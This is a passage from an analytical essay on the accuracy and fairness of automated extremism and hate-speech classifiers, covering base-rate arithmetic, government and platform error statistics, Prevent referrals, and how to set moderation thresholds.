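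The labels may make the models look worse than they were. For 510 of the tweets, three annotators voted and the researchers kept the label with the fewest votes, to preserve minority opinions. If two annotators thought a tweet was neutral and one thought it was sexist, a model had to answer "sexist" to be marked correct. Each of the other tweets had only one annotator. The models were also small even for 2025, so the result is better evidence that this type of error occurs than of how often current systems make it.

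Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, cause a similar problem. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts containing slurs against black people, gay people or women. (This study is separate from the similarly titled paper by de Kock and colleagues.) Annotators from the targeted groups said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to their group and then assuming the author did not.

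The researchers compared the share of annotators who wanted a post reported with Perspective's score for it. For the slur against black people, the average gap was 0.42 if the annotators assumed a black author and 0.14 if they assumed someone else. Perspective in effect scored these posts as though outsiders had written them, and never below 0.40. The gay slur showed almost no difference, and for the slur against women Perspective was slightly closer to the in-group judgments. This is strong evidence of a problem with one word, but not with reclaimed language in general.

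King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" also uses that word, in a passage about the names white people used for black men. If Perspective treated his sentence like the posts, the sentence would start from a high score even though King was protesting against the word.

Better labels may not fix this completely. The 21 annotators disagreed widely with other members of their own group, and agreement on the slur against black people was barely better than chance. The annotators all came from networks for AI researchers, so a broader sample might give different answers. But a company that asked a few black employees to write its rule could easily end up with one that most of its black users reject.

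### Tests of extremism classification

Only one of these recent studies tested extremism classification itself. In *Beyond the pale* (August 2026), Nikolaev and Mattheis looked for extremist documents in a random sample of 200,000 from Dolma, a large public collection of text for training language models. They gave four models the text of a document and a definition of extremism, and asked for a yes or no. They instructed the models to use only the content and ignore the source or author.

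They tried the British government's 2024 definition of extremism, Berger's, and that of the terrorism researcher Alex Schmid. Schmid describes extremism partly as politics that is "not acceptable to the more moderate mainstream of political life". That description would have fit abolitionists for decades.

With the British definition, the number of flagged documents ranged from 195 for Google's Gemma 4 to 587 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked the flags and rejected many of them. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged, ten for each definition:

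| Definition | Extremist | Hate speech without extremist narratives | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Berger | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Schmid | 3 | 2 | 5 |

She judged only 10 of the 30 documents extremist, even though two models had agreed on every one. Counting hate speech as a success raises the figure to 16. The other documents included four news articles, four partisan or violent texts with no extremist narrative, and four texts on local politics outside Europe and North America that she couldn't judge without knowing more about the setting. Under the British definition, the models had also flagged a text that argued against extremism and polarisation, which is the same mistake as treating a complaint about sexism as sexist.

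With only thirty documents in the sample, the true share of extremist documents among such flags could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. One person read the documents, and she knew the models had flagged all of them. Nobody checked the rejected documents for extremism the models had missed. Larger models would probably do better than the mid-sized ones in this test.

The definitions seem to have influenced the models less than one might hope. Gemma 4 flagged 205 documents under Schmid's definition and 195 under the British one, with 154 flagged under both. Nikolaev and Mattheis suspect that another model, Qwen 2.5, applied its own consistent but hidden criteria, which only partly matched the definitions it was given. If so, a government or company could narrow its definition and see little change in what the software flags.

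The overlap may also come from the choice of documents. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, and a text that calls for violence against a minority meets almost any definition of extremism. Pankhurst's speeches would better test whether the wording of the definition matters, because she counts as an extremist under some definitions but not others.

### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that runs present-day extremism classifiers on speeches by suffragettes, abolitionists, Malcolm X or Nelson Mandela with the names removed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the closest test, in which researchers gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a passage from Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet". The output recast his argument in terms of current American party conflict and was so offensive that the researchers chose not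 to publish it. Because the test examined what an old model wrote in response to a militant speech, it doesn't show whether a current model would flag the speech.

Testing a classifier on famous speeches would not settle how it reacts to the language of dissent, because the model may recognise the speeches. Its training text probably contains thousands of pages that praise Mandela and quote his 1964 statement from the dock. A model could give the statement a low extremism score because of that praise, then flag an unknown prisoner who said much the same thing. Fame could also raise a score, since pages about Malcolm X often discuss violence.

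Removing names helps only a little. "The ballot or the bullet" identifies its speaker almost as well as a name would, and Edwardian prose suggests a historical document even to a model that can't identify the author. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Who Speaks Matters*, that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity could reverse a model's hate speech classification, although larger models were more resistant.

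A better experiment would vary the threat, the anger and the cause separately. For each historical passage, researchers would write new versions in modern English. These invented examples are for a campaign for the vote:

| | Calls for damage | Doesn't call for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | These cowards have robbed us for forty years. Break their windows. | These cowards have robbed us for forty years. Never forgive them. |
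| Calm | Members who are able should break a window on Friday. | Members who are able should write to a minister on Friday. |

The researchers would then write the same four versions for other causes. These should include each movement's opponents, such as anti-suffragists and segregationists, and movements that history did not vindicate, such as Mosley's fascists. Without them, a low score for Pankhurst could mean either that a classifier gives low scores to militants in general or that it gives lower scores to causes that won. People who don't know the study's purpose should check that each rewrite kept the intended level of threat and anger.

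Each classifier would need a threshold that flags the same share of ordinary harmless posts, say 1%. Otherwise a strict classifier would look biased against dissent when it flags more of everything. Suppose one classifier then flags 90% of angry calls for damage, 80% of calm ones, 40% of angry texts without a call and 2% of calm texts without one. Adding a call for damage raises the average flag rate by 64 points, from 21% to 85%. Adding anger raises it by 24 points, from 41% to 65%. Under a rule based on the methods a text advocates, the flags on 40% of the angry but harmless texts are factual errors, and the developer should fix them. The flags on calls for damage are correct under that rule, even if one disagrees with it.

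If a classifier flagged a call to break windows in support of women's suffrage more often than an otherwise identical call to oppose it, the classifier would not be neutral, even if its written policy was.

To measure the effect of fame, the researchers would ask each model who wrote the original passage, then compare the scores of the speeches it recognised with the scores of those it did not. They could also use speeches by little-known members of the same movements, such as the secretary of a local WSPU branch, and put a famous name on some copies and an unknown one on others. Two hundred passages with eight versions each would come to 1,600 texts, far fewer than the 1.3 million sentences in Fasching and Lelkes's study. Choosing and rewriting the passages would be most of the work.

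The comparison with the branch secretary matters most for present-day dissidents, because few of them are famous. If a model gave Pankhurst's speeches low scores but flagged the secretary's for the same demands and threats, testing it only on famous speeches would make it look safer for dissidents than it is.

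## How many lawful posts and harmless people are flagged

A laboratory test can show that a classifier mistakes angry campaigners for dangerous ones, but not how often it would do so on a real platform. That depends partly on how rare dangerous posts are. If only a few posts in a million call for an attack, even a classifier with a small false-positive rate will flag far more harmless posts than dangerous ones.

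### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. In a batch of N posts, bN are real cases and the program flags r × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N posts are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total:

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If one post in 50 is extremist, a program with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 62%. If one post in 1,000 is extremist, the same program makes about 8 correct flags and 100 false ones in every 10,000 posts, so its precision falls to 7%. If 10 posts in a million are extremist, it makes 8 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones per million posts.

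When real cases are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the number of false flags for each true one is roughly f ÷ (r × b), where f is the false-positive rate, r is recall and b is the base rate. For at least half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate can be no higher than about recall times the base rate. With 80% recall and 10 real cases per million posts, the classifier can wrongly flag no more than about 8 harmless posts in a million.

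### The Home Office's video detector

Rates that low may be achievable if the target is narrow enough. In February 2018 the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* announced a program for finding Islamic State (Daesh) propaganda videos. ASI Data Science had built it with £600,000 of public money and trained it on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. According to the announcement, it detected 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy".

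Channel 4 FactCheck explained that the second figure meant 50 false flags in a random sample of a million videos. Precision then depends on how many Daesh videos the million contains:

| Daesh videos per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 50 | under 2% |

The Home Office had also claimed that only 50 videos in a million would need human review. That was wrong, because reviewers have to watch every flagged video to find out which flags are false. The department and ASI admitted the mistake to Channel 4 FactCheck, which gave the example of 150 videos to review if 100 were real. At 94% recall the program would miss six of those 100, so the exact number would be 144.

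Accuracy is a poor measure for detecting something as rare as Daesh videos. If a million videos include 100 by Daesh, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. If they include only one, it is 99.9999% accurate, which is more accurate than the Home Office's detector.

The detector also had an easier job than most extremism classifiers. ASI's John Gibson said the company had concentrated on a "canon" of official or quasi-official releases, which were well produced and extremely graphic. Speeches by militants have no such common style. Most videos in a random sample look nothing like jihadist propaganda, so a low error rate among them doesn't guarantee a low one among news reports from Syria. When FactCheck asked whether the program flagged footage of the Syrian conflict more often, Gibson replied, "I don't know with confidence," although ASI had tested it on examples likely to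 trick it.

### The QinetiQ study of quotations

A program that scores what people say can have a much higher error rate. Engineers at the defence company QinetiQ built one with British government funding in 2020–21 and posted the results in 2025. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) proposed tracking a person's statements over time and alerting an analyst when that person seemed likely to become involved in either.

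The researchers took 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection. Some of the people were Islamist or far-right terrorists and extremists. British and European Union politicians stood in for the general population. The researchers added Muslim campaigners against violence so that the program wouldn't learn to treat talk about Islam as a danger sign.

Three raters from one team separately labelled every quotation without seeing who had said it. They were to use "terrorist" only for a criminal with an ideological motive, including a willingness to kill or harm civilians. An extremist was "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy". This definition is based on belief and closely follows the British government's at the time. The combined ratings were centrist for 681 quotations, extremist for 130 and terrorist for 28.

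The researchers converted each quotation into 512 numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a classifier on nine tenths of the quotations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every quotation once. When separating terrorist quotations from all others, the classifier found 97% of the terrorist ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It did less well on extremist quotations, finding 81% of them once the researchers had removed the terrorist ones. Finding all the extremist quotations would have produced a high proportion of false flags.

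A version that had to choose among all three labels correctly identified only 47% of the quotations that raters considered extremist but not terrorist, and labelled another 43% of them terrorist. Lane and colleagues recommended running two separate detectors instead.

When terrorist statements are rare, the 5% false positive rate means that most flags are wrong. Even in this collection, where one quotation in 30 was terrorist, it amounts to about 27 correct flags and 41 false ones, a precision of 40%. With 10 real cases in a million statements, the program would make about 10 correct flags and 50,000 false ones.

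That estimate is rough because the test was small. Judging by the proportions Lane and colleagues report, nearly all the terrorist quotations came from five people. The researchers kept the training and test quotations apart, but apparently not the speakers, so the program may have learned what those five people usually talked about.

The rates also apply to quotations, not people. Someone who posts 100 harmless messages, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, has a more than 99% chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors would cluster, so a historian of terrorism might be wrongly flagged dozens of times and a gardener never. A program given one statement by a dangerous person will also often fail to flag it, since only about a quarter of the terrorists' own quotations were labelled terrorist.

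QinetiQ's tracking system was meant to solve this by combining a person's statements. The researchers demonstrated it on Osama bin Laden. After he made a few terrorist statements, the system's estimate of his state of mind stayed close to terrorism, even though his milder statements in the same period outnumbered them. They didn't measure how many harmless people the system would flag. If it misread someone's bitter joke, its estimate of that person might also be slow to return to normal.

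The researchers did not set out to include militants whom later generations vindicated. None of their categories covered someone like Pankhurst, so the study has no error rate for people like her.

### Is a detector with low precision useless?

Some critics think this arithmetic is enough to reject such systems. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006), the security writer Bruce Schneier published a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor in Norway, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Rudmin supposed that 1,000 of 300 million Americans were terrorists, and that the agency's system would flag 40% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. It would then flag 400 terrorists and about 30,000 innocent people, a precision of 1.3%. Even if it flagged 90% of the terrorists and only 3,000 innocent people, its precision would be 23%. Rudmin concluded that the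 system was useless, and compared a precision of 50% to flipping a coin.

Several of Schneier's readers spotted the mistake. If the agency picked Americans by flipping coins, only one in 300,000 of them would be a terrorist. A flag with 1.3% precision is about 4,000 times better. One reader pointed out that an agency would have to investigate fewer than 100 people to find each terrorist, which could be worthwhile if investigating them takes few resources and does little harm.

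*100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017), a literature review, gives the far higher estimate in its title. Rudmin's examples range from about three false flags per terrorist to about 75. The estimates differ mostly because each writer puts different numbers into the formula. QinetiQ's error rates would produce Munk's figure if one statement in two million were terrorist. None of these ratios was measured on a system in use.

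A second check can raise precision considerably. Suppose analysts clear 90% of Rudmin's 30,000 innocent people and keep 90% of the 400 terrorists on the list. That leaves 3,000 innocent people and 360 terrorists, a precision of 11%. But the check helps this much only if it uses different information. A reviewer who sees the same post with a high score beside it may repeat the program's mistake.

### An overall rate can hide one movement

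Even a precise detector could fail a particular group. In this invented example, a platform carries a million lawful posts, of which 1,000 come from supporters of one militant but lawful movement:

| | Lawful posts | False flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 4,400 | 0.44% |
| Whole platform | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The company could truthfully report that it wrongly flags one lawful post in 200, while the movement loses more than half of its posts. Engineers could then halve that overall rate without helping the movement, by removing 2,500 false flags on other people's posts.

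A routine audit would probably miss the problem. If auditors drew 10,000 lawful posts at random, they would find about 50 false flags, about six of them on the movement's posts. They would do better to collect only the false flags and sort them by subject. This should make the disparity easier to notice, because the movement writes 0.1% of the lawful posts but receives 12% of the false flags.

This example is deliberately extreme. The movement's false-positive rate is 120 times the platform's, whereas the highest such ratio that Proebsting and colleagues found for Google's moderation service was 3.58. But the ratio could be higher for a single movement with its own slogans than for a broad group such as a religion or a race. The Home Office's detector could also have wrongly flagged videos on one subject far more often than others. If a random million videos included 200 about the war in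 Syria, and 40 of the 50 false flags fell on those, their false-positive rate would be 20%.

### Prevent referrals

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures from its Prevent programme on what happens after someone reports a person as a possible extremist. Teachers, police officers and others make these reports, so the figures measure human judgement. Software may soon play a larger part, since the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) mentions tests of new ways to "spot and refer" people at risk online.

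Specialist police officers assess each referral and decide whether to send it to a Channel panel, a local group that can include council, health and education staff. The panel may adopt the case and offer mentoring or other support, which the person can refuse.

Referrals to the UK's anti-terror programme in England and Wales rose 39% to a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025 (Rennolds, 2026, *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). They concerned 9,957 people (STV News, *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*). Panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810 (ASIS International, *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*), or about 18% of referrals.

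The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) puts the share of referrals adopted as cases at 17% in the year to March 2025, compared with 7% a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the department now counts a case when a panel adopts it, whereas it used to wait until the person consented. Of the people whose cases panels adopted that year, 767 are recorded as consenting, which is about 9% of the 8,778 referrals and the same as the average for the previous nine years. The people making referrals had therefore probably not become much better at choosing whom to refer.

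The adopted share can't be treated as precision, because the other 82% or so of referrals aren't all false positives. In the year to March 2025, 6,999 referrals ended before any panel discussed them. Officials directed 4,363 of these people to other services, such as schools, health services and councils. Many presumably needed help, even if radicalisation was not the problem. The remaining 2,636 required no further action. That category includes people with no susceptibility to radicalisation, people whom Prevent was already supporting, and people too dangerous for it to manage. The Home Office doesn't give separate totals for the three.

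A closed case can also be a false negative. In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. People had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021 because of his interest in terrorist attacks and school shootings. Officials found no fixed ideology, and a government review later concluded that they had closed his case too early. A count that treats every referral officials did not take up as a false positive would wrongly include all three of his.

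Adoption doesn't prove that someone is dangerous either, because panels adopt some cases to find out whether there is any risk. An independent commission on counter-terrorism found that some people in adopted cases were "not considered a real risk of radicalisation", according to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds*. Nobody can observe whether someone who received support would have committed an attack without it.

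The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, but also that its 159 panels are discussing more borderline cases. That raises the risk that different areas decide similar cases differently, so whether a referral looks like a false alarm may depend partly on where the person lives. The auditors want the Home Office to agree a single view of the threshold.

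The adopted share varies far more by type of concern than by year:

| Concern, year to March 2025 | Referrals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist extremism | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| No ideology, but another susceptibility | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |

Over half of all referrals fall in the last two rows. The rate there is low partly because the Home Office wants people to report worrying behaviour before any ideology is clear.

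Many referrals concern schoolchildren. The Children's Commissioner for England counted 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 and found that 79% were closed without progressing through the programme. At least 65% of the cases referred by schools and colleges went back to education settings. A witness told a House of Commons committee that teachers are "frightened of missing anything because the consequences could be so great". Their fear is understandable after the Southport attack, but a teacher who refers every doubtful case is in effect using a very low threshold.

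These statistics contain little about political dissent. STV News reports only 32 referrals for left-wing extremism in the year to September 2025, about 0.3% of the total, so Prevent does not appear to be recording many left-wing campaigners under that label, though referrers could have reported some lawful protesters under others. The published categories don't separate people who threatened violence from people who only held strong opinions.

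### Removals and appeals under European Union rules

An appeal is the nearest equivalent to a Channel panel for posts. A European Union regulation on terrorist content requires platforms to accept complaints from users about removals made under it, and to publish the results. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists 4,351 complaints about the company's enforcement of its policy on violent and hateful entities in the EU. X granted 450 of them, about 10%.

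Unlike X's report, the *Transparency Report* (2026) from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the number of items removed. In 2025, hosting companies based or legally represented in Germany removed 10,562 items under special measures against terrorist content, which can include automated filters. Users complained about 42 of them, and the companies restored seven.

Those seven items are 17% of the 42 complaints but only 0.07% of the removals. The share of removals that were wrong would be 0.07% if users had complained about every wrongful removal and the companies had judged every complaint correctly. It would be 17% if the complaints were a fair sample of all removals. Neither assumption is plausible, because some people whose posts were lawful won't have known how to complain or won't have wanted to draw attention to themselves, while people with strong cases were probably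 more likely to try. The true share could be almost anything between the two figures, or even higher, since the companies were judging their own decisions.

The German federal police issued 245 binding removal orders in 2025. They received objections to six and withdrew all six orders. They also sent 29,792 non-binding requests, over 100 times as many, to remove criminal content, not all of it terrorist, and found that companies had removed or disabled the material in 93% of cases. The regulator doesn't report how many of those removals were mistakes.

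Appeal figures for moderation in general are much larger. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Those decisions cover every kind of rule, from spam to nudity, so the 30% figure doesn't show how often platforms reverse extremism decisions.

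Users can also take disputes to outside bodies, but some of their wins are not evidence of whether the original decision was right. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default rulings, in which the centre finds for the user without seeing the disputed content because the platform failed to supply it. Comparisons between companies are also risky because each publisher defines its figures differently, as Maynard warns in *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, a collection of transparency reports. Spotify's figures, for example, cover only terrorism, while Meta's cover a broader set of policies.

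### Arabic posts

The strongest evidence that a platform wrongly removed more posts from one group of speakers than another comes from a review of Meta's moderation. Meta commissioned the review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility after fighting broke out in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta also left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules.

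Some mistakes began with official lists. An employee of a Meta contractor blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. People who searched the hashtag for posts about the mosque got no results.

According to an internal Facebook document leaked in 2021 and reported by *Politico*, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions in some sample were wrong, a precision of 23%. If it were a false-positive rate, Facebook would have been deleting most of what its Arabic-speaking users wrote, which is hardly plausible. Outsiders cannot work out what share of lawful Arabic posts Facebook deleted without knowing the size of the sample or the number of posts scanned.

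The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights later interviewed 62 officials and other experts who deal with terrorist content online. It concluded that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners see this pattern, but they can't measure its size.

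### Records of the Syrian war

The same uncertainty affects the lost records of the Syrian war. In 2017 YouTube deleted videos by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, after its software labelled his research as extremist material. Higgins suspected that the program was reacting to the soundtrack and things like black flags. The label was a factual error, since he was investigating the conflict, not promoting anyone in it.

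Other deletions are harder to classify. Higgins told Channel 4 FactCheck that some groups in Syria that "you would definitely consider extremist" also post material that helps investigators. A film in which fighters celebrate an execution may be both propaganda and the best evidence against them. Even if a prosecutor needed the film, removing it would correctly apply a ban on propaganda, so any error would be in the ban itself. A better rule might hide the film from the public but preserve a copy.

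Syrian Archive's count of more than 206,000 unavailable videos includes both kinds of deletion, along with any videos that users removed themselves. *Video Unavailable* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) gives a rough proportion. Human Rights Watch rechecked 5,396 items of online content that its reports had cited as evidence of abuses around the world, and found that 619, about 11%, were gone. Experienced investigators had judged these items worth citing, so their disappearance matters more than the average deletion. But in most cases the organisation could not determine who had removed an item or under what rule.

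### The figures that platforms could publish

Large platforms do not appear to publish the false-positive rate of any extremism classifier they use, either overall or for a particular language or movement. They could estimate the overall rate with little work, because they already know how many posts a classifier scans and how many it flags. Trained reviewers could check a random 1,000 flags to estimate the share that are wrong to within about three percentage points. If a classifier scans 100 million posts and flags 200,000, and reviewers find that 40% of the sampled flags are wrong, then about 80,000 of the flags are false and the false-positive rate is about 0.08%.

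Measuring how often one movement's lawful posts are flagged takes slightly more work. Reviewers would need to collect perhaps 1,000 of them, including any that the company had already deleted, and run the classifier on them. A rate of 60% would be obvious. Outside researchers can't do this properly because they can't see the deleted posts.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed cases are among millions of unflagged posts. If a platform has 10 real cases per million posts and its program misses two of them, a reviewer would have to read about 500,000 randomly chosen unflagged posts to find one.

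## Where to set the threshold and what a flag should trigger

A classifier can be useful even if nine in ten of its flags are wrong, as long as they only bring posts to a reviewer's attention. If every flag sends a name to the police, even a far more precise classifier can do serious harm. Some people therefore want to keep the detectors of militant speech, accept that some flags will always be wrong, and limit what a flag can trigger.

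### Choosing which errors to make

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek states this view most fully in *Governing Online Speech* (2021). American courts decide free-speech cases one speaker at a time and go to great lengths to avoid silencing anyone wrongly. Douek argues that large platforms can't work like this. Facebook acted on more than 105 million items in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts, so even a very careful company would have made a huge number of mistakes.

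In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Its software then blocked volunteers sewing masks for medical staff, while some commercial mask advertisements kept running. A stricter system would have stopped more profiteers but also more volunteers. Douek thinks the useful question is whether Facebook should prefer to block volunteers or miss profiteers, and how many of each mistake are tolerable.

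Douek combines this acceptance of error with proportionality, a test that many constitutional courts use. A restriction on speech must have a stated purpose, serve that purpose, and go no further than necessary. A company should therefore consider warnings, labels and limits on sharing before it deletes anything. It also owes a fuller procedure to someone who loses an account than to someone whose post gets a link to more information. Douek wants companies to publish and defend their error rates and to give people a reliable way to correct mistakes. Her example of success is the spam filter, which works on probabilities and regularly blocks legitimate email, though hardly anyone now objects to it.

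Spam is an easy case because nearly everyone agrees that it should be removed. Douek concedes that nobody gave platforms the authority to weigh speech against safety, and that the two have no common unit. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek answers that companies already do this weighing in private, and that outsiders can criticise it only if the companies do it in public.

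Companies can also use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In August 2020 a militia's Facebook page called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Facebook left the page up, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this an "operational mistake". Reporters then found that users had reported the page's event 455 times, 66% of all reports about events that day. A system that clears an event responsible for two thirds of a day's event reports has a more serious fault than the occasional misses that any system will make.

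### When a flag justifies action

Douek declines to propose a formula for weighing these interests. Decision theory offers a simple one, which at least shows what someone must assume to defend a threshold.

Let p be the probability that a flagged post is a real case. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless post (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a real one (a false negative). A company that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its average loss is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

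p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should act above 1%.

The table applies the rule to four actions and two kinds of feared harm. The harm values are invented and scaled so that one needless review counts as 1. The harm from not acting is what the action would have prevented on average, so it is low for actions that rarely work.

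| Action | Cost if the post is harmless | Cost of not acting, vandalism | Threshold, vandalism | Cost of not acting, killing | Threshold, killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1 | 99 | 1% | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Removing the post | 20 | 60 | 25% | 980 | 2% |
| Closing the account | 200 | 100 | 67% | 1,800 | 10% |
| Report to the police | 1,000 | 250 | 80% | 19,000 | 5% |

If a post has a 10% chance of being a real call for vandalism, reviewing it carries an average loss of 0.9, compared with 9.9 for ignoring it, so someone should review it. Reporting its author to the police would carry an average loss of 900 and prevent an average loss of only 25.

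No single threshold works for all four actions. A company that used 1% for everything could report up to 99 harmless people for each real vandal. With a threshold of 80%, it would not look at a post that had a 50% chance of being a real call for damage.

The order of the thresholds can also change. With these numbers, a possible killing justifies a police report at a lower probability than closing an account, although a report is much harsher on a harmless person. This is because a killer who loses an account can open another, whereas police can search a house. Someone who thinks police visits rarely prevent attacks would enter a smaller number, which would raise the threshold for a report.

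Real flags often fall between these thresholds. In the earlier example, where one post in 1,000 is extremist, precision is 7%, so the average flag for vandalism would justify a review but not removal. If only 10 posts per million were real threats to life, the same program's precision would be 0.08%, which is enough to justify only a review.

The formula needs a probability, and a classifier's score isn't one. To find out what a score of 0.83 means, a company has to check a sample of posts that scored about 0.83 and find what share are real cases of extremism. That share will change when the platform's users or the news change.

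The formula also treats each post separately, as if reviewers were unlimited. A needless review takes a few minutes, but it also delays any real threat waiting behind it in the queue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. For a team like that, a very low threshold for review could mean reading the worst messages later.

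### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula adds up the harm from errors without regard to who suffers it. Six hundred wrongful removals count the same whether they affect 600 unconnected people or one movement that loses most of its posts. The movement's loss is greater, because its members can no longer find each other or answer their critics. A company could limit the false-positive rate for any one movement, but without a better classifier, it might have to raise the threshold for that movement and miss more real threats from it.

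Some people also keep quiet without ever being flagged. Researchers have measured a similar effect from government surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) found that people in 11 countries also made fewer Google searches for terms that might get them into trouble with the American government.

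Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) measured willingness to speak, which is closer to dissent than the reading those studies examined. She reminded some of about 250 Americans that the government monitors online activity, then asked them all how willing they would be to discuss US air strikes against Islamic State. The reminder made participants who thought surveillance was justified less willing to express an opinion they believed was unpopular. The sample was small, and people don't always do what they say they would. None of the three studies measured the effect of an extremism classifier, which many users may not know about, but they make it hard to assume that the effect is zero.

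A third omission is the loss to society if software delays a correct moral argument. If removing posts had delayed votes for women by even a year, millions of women would have gone another year without the vote. Nobody can defensibly estimate this loss without knowing the chance that a movement is right, the chance that a flag delays it, and the length of the delay. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If militancy delayed votes for women, as some historians think, hiding calls to break windows might have brought the vote sooner. The possible loss is a good reason for companies to be very reluctant to remove arguments, but a much weaker reason to leave up instructions for an attack, since other people can make the same argument without the instructions.

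False negatives also do hidden harm. If a platform leaves threats up, the people they target may stop posting, leave politics or stay away from a place of worship, and none of that appears in a count of attacks. Douek notes that removing abuse may increase total speech because people it had frightened off feel able to return, though she regards this as a question for research. Anyone who counts self-censorship as a harm of false positives should count it for false negatives too.

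### Why a higher threshold doesn't fix a bad rule

Raising the threshold usually removes factual errors first, because news reports, jokes and quotations tend to look less like the training examples than real calls to violence do. Rule errors are more likely to remain. Pankhurst's line about windows, for example, is a very clear call for vandalism, so it would stay flagged at almost any threshold.

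Suppose a program flags 100 posts. Fifty are calls for damage that nobody defends, 40 are factual errors, and 10 are disputed calls like Pankhurst's. The company raises the threshold, and the program now flags 45 of the first group, 5 of the second and all 10 of the third. Factual errors have fallen by seven eighths, but disputed calls have risen from 10% of the flags to 17%. The program also misses five of the calls nobody defends that it flagged before.

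A classifier built on a belief-based definition of extremism might score a mild critic of parliamentary government at 0.6 and a furious one at 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would then spare the mild critic but still flag the furious one, who may be just as peaceful.

In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst (2022) calls disagreement over what counts as hate speech a subjectivity problem and warns companies not to confuse it with an accuracy problem, such as telling a dog from a muffin.

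Images of child sexual abuse are a useful contrast to extremist content because almost everyone agrees that they are harmful and that platforms should remove them quickly. OpenAI bans using its services to sexualise anyone under 18, and no one expects a later generation to vindicate people who break that rule. Nearly all of a classifier's errors are therefore mistakes about what an image shows, and a company can choose its threshold by comparing the number of abuse images it misses with the number of innocent images it flags.

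In 2019 the internet company Cloudflare offered its customers a free tool that compares uploaded images with a database of known abuse images. As Douek recounts, Cloudflare had to decide how close a match should be. A strict threshold would miss altered copies, while a loose one could produce false alarms that waste investigators' time and bury real cases. Cloudflare let each website choose its own setting, because websites differ in what people upload and in how many reviewers they have. Letting websites set their own thresholds for militant speech would also let their owners decide how much political risk to take, and a campaigner's freedom to speak would depend on where she posted.

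### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

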